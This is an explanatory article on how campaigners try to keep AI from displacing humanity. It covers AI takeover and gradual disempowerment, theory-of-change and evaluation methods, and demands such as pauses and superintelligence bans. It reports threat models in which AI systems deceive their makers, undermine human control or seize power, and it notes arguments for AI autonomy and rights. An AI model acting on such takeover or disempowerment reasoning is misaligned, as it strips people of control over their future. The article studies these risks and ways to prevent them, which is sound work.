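# Preventing AI from displacing humanity: how people try to change the outcome, and what has worked

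## What displacement of humanity by AI means, and who could prevent it

Displacement of humanity by artificial intelligence (AI) means that humans permanently lose control over their future to AI systems, whether or not they also die out. Researchers describe two routes to it. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power against human wishes, perhaps after deceiving their makers. In gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and other institutions come to rely on AI instead of people and over time stop answering to people, without any AI system seizing power. People who fear either outcome try to prevent it by persuading, organising, legislating, voting and bargaining. Their chances depend on which route they face and how much power people still hold when they act.

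Officials and researchers usually write of "loss of control", but they define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, uses the phrase for general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems undermine it in pursuit of their own goals, which is roughly the distinction between gradual disempowerment and takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. The seriousness of the loss also depends on whether people can reverse it. A country that delegates its tax office to software and can still take it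 back has lost little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a danger that begins when people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, even though they may still have formal authority.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control through a takeover requires three things: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026, the report described early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. The *Singapore Consensus*, from August, reports that present systems use limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about the components of a takeover, well short of proof that any current system could carry one out. Much technical work on AI safety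 aims at those three conditions, but gradual disempowerment would remain possible even if all of it succeeded.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of votes, laws and consumer choice, but mainly because these systems have always needed people to run. This is easy to overlook, they argue, because nobody has seen the systems run without people.

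Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers' pay has made up about 60% of it for over a century, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. States need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and wider political rights partly to that need, and point out that even a totalitarian ruler depends on security forces who might refuse an order. Culture also depends on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

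AI could weaken the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complicated ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. A system that can do both would leave people with fewer jobs to move into. Employers would have strong reasons to switch even if nobody wished workers any harm. They can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, run it without rest, and avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with human staff. People also stop training for a trade once they expect it to disappear, which speeds up the change. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen in companies. In its scenario, the first firms to hand their trading over to AI do well, and rivals copy them. Later, a board tries to change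 direction against its AI's advice, and the company's share price falls.

Kulveit and colleagues think damage can spread from one institution to another as easily as a healthy institution can rescue an ailing one. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence policy and public attitudes, and firms that gain from automation could do the same. Fixing a problem in one institution can also create a problem in another. If wages collapse and the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people can still eat, but they come to depend on the government's payments while the government stops depending on their taxes.

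The paper distinguishes two end states. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their say in economic and political decisions shrinks towards nothing. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Either outcome could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. The word "gradual" can mislead, because the change could happen within years. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays an estimate of five to ten years and thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

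The paper describes a mechanism with historical parallels but does not claim to have measured it. It proposes indicators that somebody would still have to build, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems. The US labour share, which was steady at 60% when the paper was written, shows how much the economy still needed people at that time. It is also one of the numbers that should fall if the paper is right.

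### Whether the same campaign achieves less later

Campaigns against displacement could lose leverage as it proceeds. Strikes lose force if machines can do the work, and boycotts lose force if households account for a smaller share of spending. Protest works partly because unrest is costly and because police and soldiers may sympathise with the crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated forces to weaken both checks. Elections could continue, but with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass and what the current law is. Mowshowitz argues that the system has to keep people around to do the work now, but later won't have to.

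Some writers conclude that governments should legislate early. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI while governments still have a reason to look after the people it displaces. Its main example is the rentier state, which lives on oil income instead of its citizens' labour. The paper overstates its case when it claims that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman have incomes per head well above the world average. Those two countries support the narrower conclusion that a state which does not need its people's taxes may still pay them well while giving them little say, a comfortable form of relative disempowerment.

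Law might protect people even if the economy no longer needs their work. Matthew Barnett, an essayist who favours legal freedoms for AI systems, argued this in the comments under Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Retired people do no work, and many live comfortably on savings, investments and state support. Any single person is helpless against the rest of society combined, yet legal institutions protect that person's life and property. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Mowshowitz, makes a similar argument. An individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies hardly ever unite against one person, so Cowen expects a world of many AI systems to settle into lasting checks and balances.

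Ian Turner, answering Barnett in the same thread, asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. He also doubted that people would keep their capital for long if AI systems earned better returns on their own. The pension example has a further weakness. Working people protect pensioners because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and neither is true of AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues add that people have always written, interpreted and enforced the law, and that AI could take over much of this work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which people keep their votes and formal authority, but actual power has moved to automated processes that run whether or not people take part.

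Neither side has a real precedent, since no society has yet run without human work. Norway is perhaps the closest case. It was already a settled democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s, and it remained one. This partly supports Barnett, because it shows that institutions that are already strong can survive a large income that owes little to citizens' labour. But the Norwegian state still relied on its citizens to staff the ministries, the courts and the army.

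Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, give law an even larger role. In their game-theoretic models, people and AI systems under current law face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would badly harm both. They argue that giving AI systems rights to make contracts and hold property would lower the risk by making peaceful trade worthwhile. But a legislature would have to pass that law first, and people can be most confident of getting it while legislatures still answer to them. The legal argument therefore weakens the claim that people must lose their leverage, but much of the case for acting early remains.

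Early campaigns are harder because few people have heard of the problem, though that is changing. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October 2026. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so a movement could gain supporters and money for several years and then have less to bargain with.

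### Whether displacement is likely, or bad

Many informed people reject the premise that AI could displace humanity. ASIS, an association of security professionals, writes in its summary of the 2026 safety report that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, while others think it likely enough to take seriously.

Those who expect ordinary, governable change can point to a long record of machines that destroyed particular jobs but left people better off. Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, an OpenAI employee agreed that nobody steers the world, but said that no other species seriously competes with humans for its resources and that humans could lose this position. 80,000 Hours lists a more hopeful objection, that if people avoid the other dangers, they will have advanced AI to help them with this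 one. Mowshowitz thinks that could work, provided nobody has taken an irreversible step beforehand.

Another group accepts some loss of control and focuses on what people would gain in return. Even Kulveit and colleagues, who propose remedies for that loss, imagine it bringing less crime, better public services and faster medical research. They concede that their remedies, such as mandatory human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own, would often sacrifice value, and that a country that adopts them alone may fall behind one that does not. A state strong enough to police AI's influence on culture would also gain considerable power over what its citizens read and believe. Someone who thinks the danger is small has reason to consider these remedies more harmful than the loss of control.

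A few people would welcome AI successors, or at least would not resist them. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions the assumption that preventing human disempowerment must be the primary goal. He defends a peaceful future in which humans lose much of their relative wealth and authority without major violence and live alongside advanced AI. He compares these humans to the aristocrats of the industrial revolution, who lost rank but did not necessarily live worse, while most other people gained. The comparison depends on AI systems having interests that count morally, as the people who gained from industrialization did. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that the successors would have no conscious experiences, in which case they could not benefit.

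Resignation to displacement seems more common than enthusiasm for it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports a conversation with an engineer at a large AI company who did not want permanent disempowerment but saw no alternative, and who feared extinction more. The lecturer at Harvard had met the same attitude across the industry and rejected it. He argued that citizens do not lose their standing because a neighbour has better judgement, and he saw no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. Company heads publicly reject the idea. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reports that in November 2026 Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called the transfer of governance to AI "a bad idea". He was responding to reports that his firm's staff favoured ceding some decisions to AI.

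### The people who can decide

Campaigners think they have little time. *The Silent Consensus* reports that in autumn 2026 frontier AI systems (the most capable general models at a given time) found critical security flaws in core internet infrastructure. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) "is arriving" and that the choices of the next year would matter greatly. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his post alongside a warning from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. The occasion was a mathematician's claim, not yet verified, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with an AI model's help. Wang's and Hinton's forecasts may be wrong about the date.

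Several groups hold decisions that bear on the outcome.

| Who | What they can decide | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Which models to train, how to test them, whether to release them, how much the models may do unsupervised | A rival may go ahead |
| Developers' staff | Whether to do the work, refuse it, resign or speak publicly | Employers can replace them, in time perhaps with AI |
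| Investors | Whether to fund a developer and on what conditions | They want a return, and others may fund it anyway |
| Chip and power suppliers | Whom to supply, how much and how soon | Developers are among their best customers |
| Firms and agencies that use AI | Which decisions to delegate, and whether a person can reverse them | Competitors who delegate more |
| Legislatures | Safety duties, liability, taxes, bans | Lobbying, slow procedure, national borders |
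| Governments | Enforcement, export controls, public purchasing, treaties | Rivalry with other states |
| Courts | Who pays for harm, whether a law stands, whether a company must stop | They wait for someone to bring a case |
| Voters | Who holds office and, in some places, the fate of a ballot measure | AI is one issue among many |

The two routes to displacement differ in who could prevent them. A takeover could begin with a single developer's system, so the choices of a few companies matter most, and those companies need chips and electricity that outsiders can count and withhold. Gradual disempowerment runs through thousands of firms and public offices, each with a sensible reason to delegate a little more. Mowshowitz infers that it is much harder to stop by agreement than a takeover, because anyone who doubts that nations could pause the development of AI should doubt even more that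 they could restrain its use. A pause in development would help against both, since weaker systems replace fewer people, but it would not reverse what institutions had already delegated to existing models. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for the whole problem. A campaigner who picks one row of the table still needs a theory of change, which explains how influencing those people would keep humans in control.

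## Writing down a theory of change and testing whether it worked

A theory of change sets out the chain of causes expected to lead from an action to a desired outcome, with the assumption behind each link. The method comes from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes do what their funders hoped. *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel, 2012) traces its roots to the 1960s. In the 1990s the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, applied it to anti-poverty projects that worked on jobs, schools, housing and health in one neighbourhood at once. If unemployment fell there, evaluators could not tell from that figure alone which part of the project had helped, or whether any part had.

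In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators first draw out what a programme's staff believe about how it works, then collect data on each belief. Her example is a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people, which she breaks into fifteen steps. Young people must hear of the scheme, sign up, attend, learn something and then look for work. Employers must have jobs in that trade and hire the trainees, who must then stay. If each step held nine times in ten, independently of the rest, all fifteen would hold only about one time in five. Weiss reports that even the best schemes raised employment among participants by perhaps 5 to 10 percent. An evaluator who has followed the steps can at least see where the trainees dropped out, and therefore whether the scheme needs to address, for example, poor attendance or a lack of vacancies.

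There is little evidence that the method improves programmes. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, examined six published theory-based evaluations and found that the evaluators did not always connect their data to the theory. At least one evaluation did identify unnecessary parts of a programme. The people Vogel interviewed at 25 development organisations mostly liked the approach but warned that it would turn into paperwork if funders made it compulsory.

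### Working backwards from the outcome

In *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, Andrea Anderson has groups start planning from the long-term outcome they want, whereas most start from what they already know how to do. They then chart the conditions that must exist before the outcome can happen. At this stage she bans verbs from the chart, and groups add their own activities only when it is complete. Each condition must be necessary for the outcome, and together the conditions must be sufficient for it. For each one, the group writes down who or what will change, by how much and by when.

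"Keep humans in control of AI" would fail her first test, because nobody could tell from it what has to happen or when it has happened. An imaginary campaign might choose a narrower goal: within three years, no developer in the country trains a stronger model until outside inspectors have tested its last one. The campaign then works backwards from that goal. Somebody must be able to stop a developer that would rather go ahead, which requires an agency with legal powers and competent staff. Creating the agency requires a law, and passing the law requires a majority in the legislature, which may depend on a few undecided members. The campaigner can now pick one of those members and find out who influences her, which might be her voters, her party's leaders, a colleague she trusts or a large employer in her district.

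Planners write the assumption behind each link underneath it. Vogel describes a simple way to find these assumptions, which the aid organisation CARE International used in 19 peace-building projects. Staff completed a sentence of the form "if we do this, then that will change, because". A campaigner might write, "If twenty doctors from the member's district write to her, then she will back the bill, because she has no settled view and trusts doctors." The campaigner can check both parts of that reason before anyone writes a letter.

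PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, has published its own *Theory of Change*. In it, the halt comes about through an international treaty, or through a stoppage at one of the few companies that design and make AI chips. Protests, lobbying and public information are supposed to produce the political will. The weak step is from informing politicians to getting them to act. PauseAI describes the core issue as politicians' lack of information and emotional insight, but concedes that politicians who understood the risk might still refuse to slow their own country down, for economic and strategic reasons. A treaty could answer that worry by slowing every country at once. The plan therefore assumes that politicians will expect rival states to join and comply, and more information about AI risk does little to create that expectation.

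### The outcome ladder

Campaigns tend to report petitions, meetings and marchers, which are activities but are commonly mistaken for outcomes. A seven-stage outcome ladder separates activities from outcomes by recording only changes in other people.

| Stage | What has changed | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People have heard of the danger | News coverage, searches, recognition in polls |
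| Opinion | More of them agree with the campaign | Polls that repeat the same wording |
| Priority | The issue weighs more in what they do | Votes, donations, calls to legislators |
| Promise | A politician or company makes a public commitment | A manifesto, a published company policy |
| Binding decision | Someone can now enforce the commitment | A law, court order, treaty or contract |
| Compliance | The people it covers do what it requires | Inspections, audits, penalties |
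| Change in what is built | Developers build or release different systems than they otherwise would have | Training runs they cancelled, abilities they removed |

Opinion and priority need separate rows because a voter can agree with a campaign and never act on it. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue affects someone's vote or actions. Only the last stage directly lowers the chance of an AI takeover. For gradual disempowerment, that stage also has to cover what institutions hand over to AI systems after developers have built them.

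Events do not always follow the order of the table. An engineer may persuade her manager to drop a dangerous feature without the public ever hearing of it. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, give the example of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed guarantee of sex equality in the US constitution. The campaign for it failed, yet the courts later delivered much of what it had wanted. Gains can also be lost. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 passed with support from both US parties but, according to Teles and Schmitt, unravelled bit by bit over the years. A campaign that stopped measuring its results when the amendment failed or the tax act passed would have missed these later changes.

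### Putting numbers on the chain

Suppose the imaginary campaigner sends one message to one legislator and guesses at the chance of each link. The numbers are fictional.

| Link | Chance, if the earlier links hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The message reaches the legislator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It changes her position | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Her vote decides whether the bill passes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The agency enforces the law | 0.5 | 0.005 |
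| The law alters frontier development | 0.2 | 0.001 |

The message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing what developers build. At those odds, spending an afternoon on a letter could well be worthwhile for someone who thinks the danger is serious, but a year's budget might do more good elsewhere.

Doubling any one of the five numbers doubles the result to 0.002, but some of the numbers can rise further than others. Making delivery certain would only double the result, because its probability is already 0.5. Approaching a legislator whose vote was sure to decide the matter would raise the result tenfold. The campaigner cannot make a vote closer but can choose whom to approach, and a committee chair who alone decides whether the bill gets a hearing may be a better target than an ordinary member.

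The result is a poor forecast. If each guess could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true figure could lie anywhere between about 0.00003 and 0.032, a thousandfold range. The exercise is more useful for comparing plans. Two plans for passing the same law share the last two links, so an error in those links doesn't change which plan ranks higher.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only when each one is the chance of that link *given* that the earlier ones held. People often estimate each link separately under ordinary conditions and miss that one event can change the probability of several links. Suppose there is a one in five chance of a serious AI accident. After an accident, the legislator changes her position with probability 0.6 and the agency enforces the law with probability 0.9. Without one, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.5, as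 in the table, but the chance that both links hold is 0.14 instead of 0.10, which brings the chance of the whole chain to 0.0014. About three-quarters of that chance comes from the accident scenario.

Raising the chance that one link holds can also lower the chance that another does. The more a law would constrain developers, the harder they will fight it, so a bill with a good chance in the last row of the table may have a lower chance in the third.

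The calculation should also include the chance that the message backfires. Suppose the campaigner does not know how the legislator would have voted, and the message has a 0.2 chance of winning her vote and a 0.05 chance of losing a vote she would have cast for the bill. The message then raises the chance that she votes for the bill by 0.15, and the estimate for the whole chain falls from 0.001 to 0.00075. If the two chances were equal, the message would achieve nothing on average, and if the second were larger, it would do harm. Some harms arise outside the chain and may be larger than the benefit. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of an outcome ten times as bad as success is good would cancel the expected benefit of a 0.001 chance of success.

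Campaigners disagree about how large the risk of backfiring is. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post, argues that small protests held too early could make people harder to persuade later, because many would first encounter the issue through protesters who looked like a fringe group. A commenter called that fear baseless and replied that small protests are the only way to get to big ones. Teles and Schmitt warn that small wins can also backfire. An early success can rouse opponents, and a modest law can exhaust the volunteers who pushed for it while letting politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

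### Why preparation matters

The accident scenario resembles an idea in political science that John Kingdon set out in a 1984 book. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes the book as an account of how governments make policy when there is more than one way to think about a problem. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and politics usually develop separately. Officials worry about a problem without knowing what to do about it, specialists refine proposals that nobody in power has asked for, and elections and the public mood change for unrelated reasons. Major change becomes possible when all three come together, during what Kingdon called a policy window.

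A crisis can open a window for policy change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that people can also open one by working on both the proposals and the politics and repeatedly trying to join them. Even the appointment of a new judge may shift the politics. But windows are short. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to consider solutions from scratch, and that most windows close unused. To have a chance of passing a bill after an AI accident, a campaigner will probably need a draft, a sponsor and answers to the obvious objections before the accident happens.

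The US health care law of 2010 fits this account well. Teles and Schmitt write that advocacy groups and think tanks had settled the outlines in advance and given presidential candidates a workable plan. Foundations had paid for years of discussions that included groups that could have blocked reform, such as small business. As early as 2007, funders had set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots pressure on key legislators.

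A policy window is much easier to recognize after it has closed than to predict, and almost any successful law can be explained afterwards as a problem, a proposal and favorable politics coming together. The account therefore helps little with timing, but it does give a reason to fund work that shows no results in quiet years. A funder who looks only for movement up the outcome ladder would cut that work. Opponents can also prepare, and an AI company with its own draft law ready may take advantage of the window first.

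Teles and Schmitt go further and doubt that funders should judge campaigns by their plans at all. They argue that politics changes too abruptly and that opponents adapt. Phone calls to Congress, for example, lost most of their influence when every cause began to organise them. They want funders to spread their money over many bets and judge organisations by how well they read events and change course. Their criticism applies to plans that funders treat as contracts with fixed interim goals, but much less to writing down assumptions, since campaigners who have done so can see which ones a surprise has proved wrong.

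### Working out what a campaign caused

If the bill passes, judging the campaign requires estimating what would have happened without the campaign, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, but a drug trial can estimate it by giving the drug to a random half of the patients and comparing the two halves. Campaigners can test some of their work this way, for example by choosing at random which voters receive a leaflet, but they can't choose at random which countries pass a national law.

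In a natural experiment, researchers use an accidental difference between groups in place of random assignment. For example, they might compare towns where rain kept people away from a protest with towns where it stayed dry. The comparison works only if the rain affects the later result through the protest alone, and it requires many towns. Campaigns about frontier AI usually target a handful of companies and legislatures, which is too few for this kind of comparison.

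That leaves close study of the single case, or process tracing. The investigator lists the rival explanations for a result and looks for evidence that would be likely under one and unlikely under the others. Suppose the bill gained a clause on outside inspectors, and the campaign claims credit. If its briefing paper reached the drafters only after they had written the clause, the claim is wrong. If the paper arrived earlier, the claim is only slightly stronger, because drafters receive papers from many groups. Researchers call this a hoop test. An odd phrase that appeared only in the briefing paper and the clause would be much stronger evidence. Looking for such a phrase is a smoking-gun test, and failing it barely weakens the claim, since drafters often reword what they borrow. The investigator should search just as hard for evidence of the rival explanations, such as an aide's draft of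 the clause from before the campaign began.

An investigator can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much a finding like this should change their mind. Suppose they start with a 20% probability that the campaign was decisive, meaning that the result would not have happened without it. They then find evidence that is three times as likely if the campaign was decisive as if it was not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

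The same calculation can be done with a hundred campaigns, twenty of which were decisive. The evidence turns up in 12 of the 20 decisive campaigns (60%) and 16 of the other 80 (20%). An investigator who finds it therefore has a 12 in 28 chance, or about 43%, of looking at a decisive campaign. If she searches and finds nothing, the probability drops from 20% to about 11%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the 43% to 69%, but a second interview with the same legislative aide is hardly independent.

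So even fairly good evidence can leave it more likely than not that a campaign was unnecessary. Weak evidence, such as a campaign claiming credit in its annual report, should barely change the 20% estimate, because campaigns are about equally likely to claim credit whether or not they deserve it.

The ratio of three is itself a judgment, and an investigator who wants the campaign to have worked can convince herself that it should be ten. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, try to limit this bias with explicit criteria for which data to collect and how much confidence to place in each finding. They demonstrate the approach on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. Even with careful judgment, the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect, as the International Institute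 for Environment and Development cautions in *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*. The odd phrase in the clause may therefore prove that the campaign shaped the law without showing whether the clause made anyone safer.

An outcome may also have had several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. This could be true of the pauses that AI companies announced in 2026, which followed both outside pressure and the companies' own safety incidents. In other cases, a campaign may only have made a decision happen sooner. That can still matter a great deal if people lose leverage over time, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

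People tend to credit whoever acted last, such as the senator who announced the deciding vote or the group that met her the day before. But if a bill passes by one vote, every vote for it was necessary, including those settled before the final day. Teles and Schmitt trace the health care law partly to academic work on costs at Dartmouth College and to political organising that had little to do with health. If ten groups were each necessary, each can truthfully claim that the law would have failed without it, so a funder who adds up their claims will count one law ten times.

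### Campaigns that lost

Campaigners like to study movements that won, which can mislead them about what works. If 80% of successful campaigns held large marches, campaigners still need to know how many failed campaigns did the same. If that share is also 80%, campaigns that held large marches were no more likely to win than those that didn't.

Teles and Schmitt compare the campaign for the health care law with the campaign, in the same years, for a US law limiting carbon emissions through tradable permits. Climate campaigners prepared for more than a decade. They had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a wide range of well-funded groups behind a single proposal, and substantial support from large companies. Their bill never reached the floor of the Senate. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck, and they add that most advocacy looks more like the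 climate effort than like health reform. Someone who had interviewed only the health reformers would have recommended early preparation, a broad coalition and business support, all of which the climate campaigners had.

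## Choosing what to demand

A campaign against displacement has to choose its demands before it can decide whom to persuade. Campaigners make six main demands, ranging from a worldwide halt in AI development to rules that only require companies to report what they are doing. The demands rest on different assumptions about how people might lose control, and compliance with some is much easier to check than with others.

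| Demand | It would prevent displacement only if | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Global halt to frontier development | Every capable country joins, inspectors can find secret training, and existing systems are safe enough to live with | Inspectors find no large training runs anywhere |
| Conditional pause promised by company heads | The promises are sincere and something makes all the companies stop at once | Public promises, then auditors in every company confirming the stop |
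| Ban on superintelligence | Regulators can recognise its approach before a developer gets there | Hard to tell, since every developer complies until one doesn't |
| Slower pace | Researchers and institutions use the extra time well | Progress stays below a rate fixed in advance |
| Transparency, audits and incident reports | Somebody acts on the information | Published reports, and penalties for hiding problems |
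| Protection of human influence over institutions | People keep the skill and authority to overrule AI, and use them | Staff reverse AI decisions and can work without the system |

### PauseAI and the missing constituency

PauseAI wants the broadest halt. The proposal PauseAI (2024) published that October covered any general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the previous year. Developers would have to guarantee a model's safety before training it if it had more than a trillion parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns), needed more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or was likely to outdo GPT-4. All UN members would sign a treaty creating an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve training runs and releases. Narrow systems, such as software that spots cancer in scans, would still be allowed. If nobody ever learned to make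 the general systems safe, the ban would be permanent. The following February, PauseAI (2025) narrowed its main demand to "the most powerful general AI systems". Many ordinary models now exceed GPT-4, so the older wording would have covered them too.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes (2026) explain why PauseAI, which Fournes runs, campaigns only for a pause. They regard the pause as a means and say they would back a better one if it appeared. But they think a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies and needs one demand that volunteers in many countries can defend. A 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause gives their view some support. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the letter was such a diluted compromise that the organisers of a later debate could not find anyone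 to argue for it.

Their second claim is that policymakers have heard enough good arguments but lack a constituency, meaning voters who visibly care. They imagine an expert from ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators, visiting a member of the European Parliament. The member finds the briefing convincing but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital, annoy an industry her government is courting, and put her ahead of colleagues who prefer to wait. None of her constituents has mentioned the subject. If they had been writing to her for six months, the same briefing would give her something she could act on and defend. Something similar happened at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

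Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does usually keeps her clients, but one who loses money alone goes out of business. It is therefore safer to be wrong along with everyone else than to be right before them, and a visible movement would mean that politicians were not taking a position alone. Da Rui and Fournes follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in thinking that politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, so even clumsy letters count if enough people send them. In the comments, an Australian volunteer recalls a politician's aide telling him that no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys showed that most people were worried about it.

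This is a better theory than the one in PauseAI's older plan, in which the problem was politicians' lack of information, but the evidence for it is still thin. Politicians may also ask for more public support as a polite way to turn down a request, and we can't know from Bricmont's remark what she would have done if she had received more letters. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but argue that companies and governments have far stronger reasons to press on with AI than they had with cloning.

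They list five conditions for a pause: a public mandate, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a technical framework ready to use, and the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action. PauseAI hopes to supply the public mandate, the political will and the capacity to respond to a sudden event, and leaves the other two to experts and policy organisations. A serious accident could help meet several of these conditions at once, so the group wants its network in place beforehand. In mid-2026 it expected to run out of money that October.

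### Promises from company heads

The protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) makes a smaller demand, that the head of every leading AI company publicly promise to pause frontier development if all the others do the same. In an early version of its appeal, the group also called for independent auditors to check compliance. It noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January 2026 that he was open to the idea. In March, Michaël Trazzi, who organises the group's marches, specified that the other companies must stop "credibly" (*Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, 2026). By July he had added China to the condition.

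Company heads often say they would like to slow down but can't do it alone, so it is hard for them to gracefully refuse to promise that they will stop if the others do. Refusing would cast doubt on their explanation. Anyone can also see whether they have made the promise. But if every company promises to stop once the others have stopped, they can all keep racing without breaking their word, so someone still has to set a date for stopping.

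Even then, a sincere company may hesitate. Suppose its head assigns a value of 4 to everyone pausing, 3 to racing while the others pause, 2 to everyone racing, and 1 to pausing while others race, and that a single holdout is as bad as several. If *p* is the chance that all her rivals pause, pausing is worth 1 + 3*p* to her and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so she should pause when *p* is above one half. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of pausing, *p* is 59% with five rivals, so she pauses, but 48% with seven, so she races. Adding Chinese developers to the condition makes the pause more useful, but it also makes the promise less likely to take effect because more rivals have to pause.

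If she values racing alone at 4 and a shared pause at 3, racing is worth more to her whatever *p* is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in this prisoner's dilemma. Promises cannot solve it, but a large enough penalty for racing could.

Other proposals tie the pause to evidence of danger. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop together when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a treaty that would start a pause when government safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable. Either trigger avoids the need to set a date in advance, but the tests must detect the danger in time.

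Later in 2026, Trazzi's group also asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to impose a halt within the city. The rationale for this demand is weaker than for the conditional promise. The promise was made conditional because of rivals' behaviour, and a halt in one city does not bind those rivals.

### A slower pace, or a ban on the final step

In July 2026, more than 1,200 staff at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not call for an actual slowdown. They worry that AI will soon automate AI research, so that its abilities grow faster than anyone's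 understanding of them.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's blunt reply to the insiders' statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." It also reports the suspicion that large companies want rules to keep out smaller ones. Sinofsky's point applies less to junior staff, and a company that stopped alone might only lose its lead to another. A more practical weakness of the statement is that it has no agreed measure of pace and no level that triggers a slowdown, so nobody could say that the companies had failed to keep to it.

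A ban on superintelligence can be easier to sign than a halt to AI development because it leaves today's products alone. The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, collected signatures for such a ban from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Enforcing it would require most of the same controls as a halt. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research, and he acknowledges that dangerous work is hard to tell from harmless work. The ban would also have to cover systems weaker than superintelligence, because a regulator who waited for proof that a system was superintelligent would act too late, and the signatories have not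 had to agree on where it should start.

### The case for asking for less

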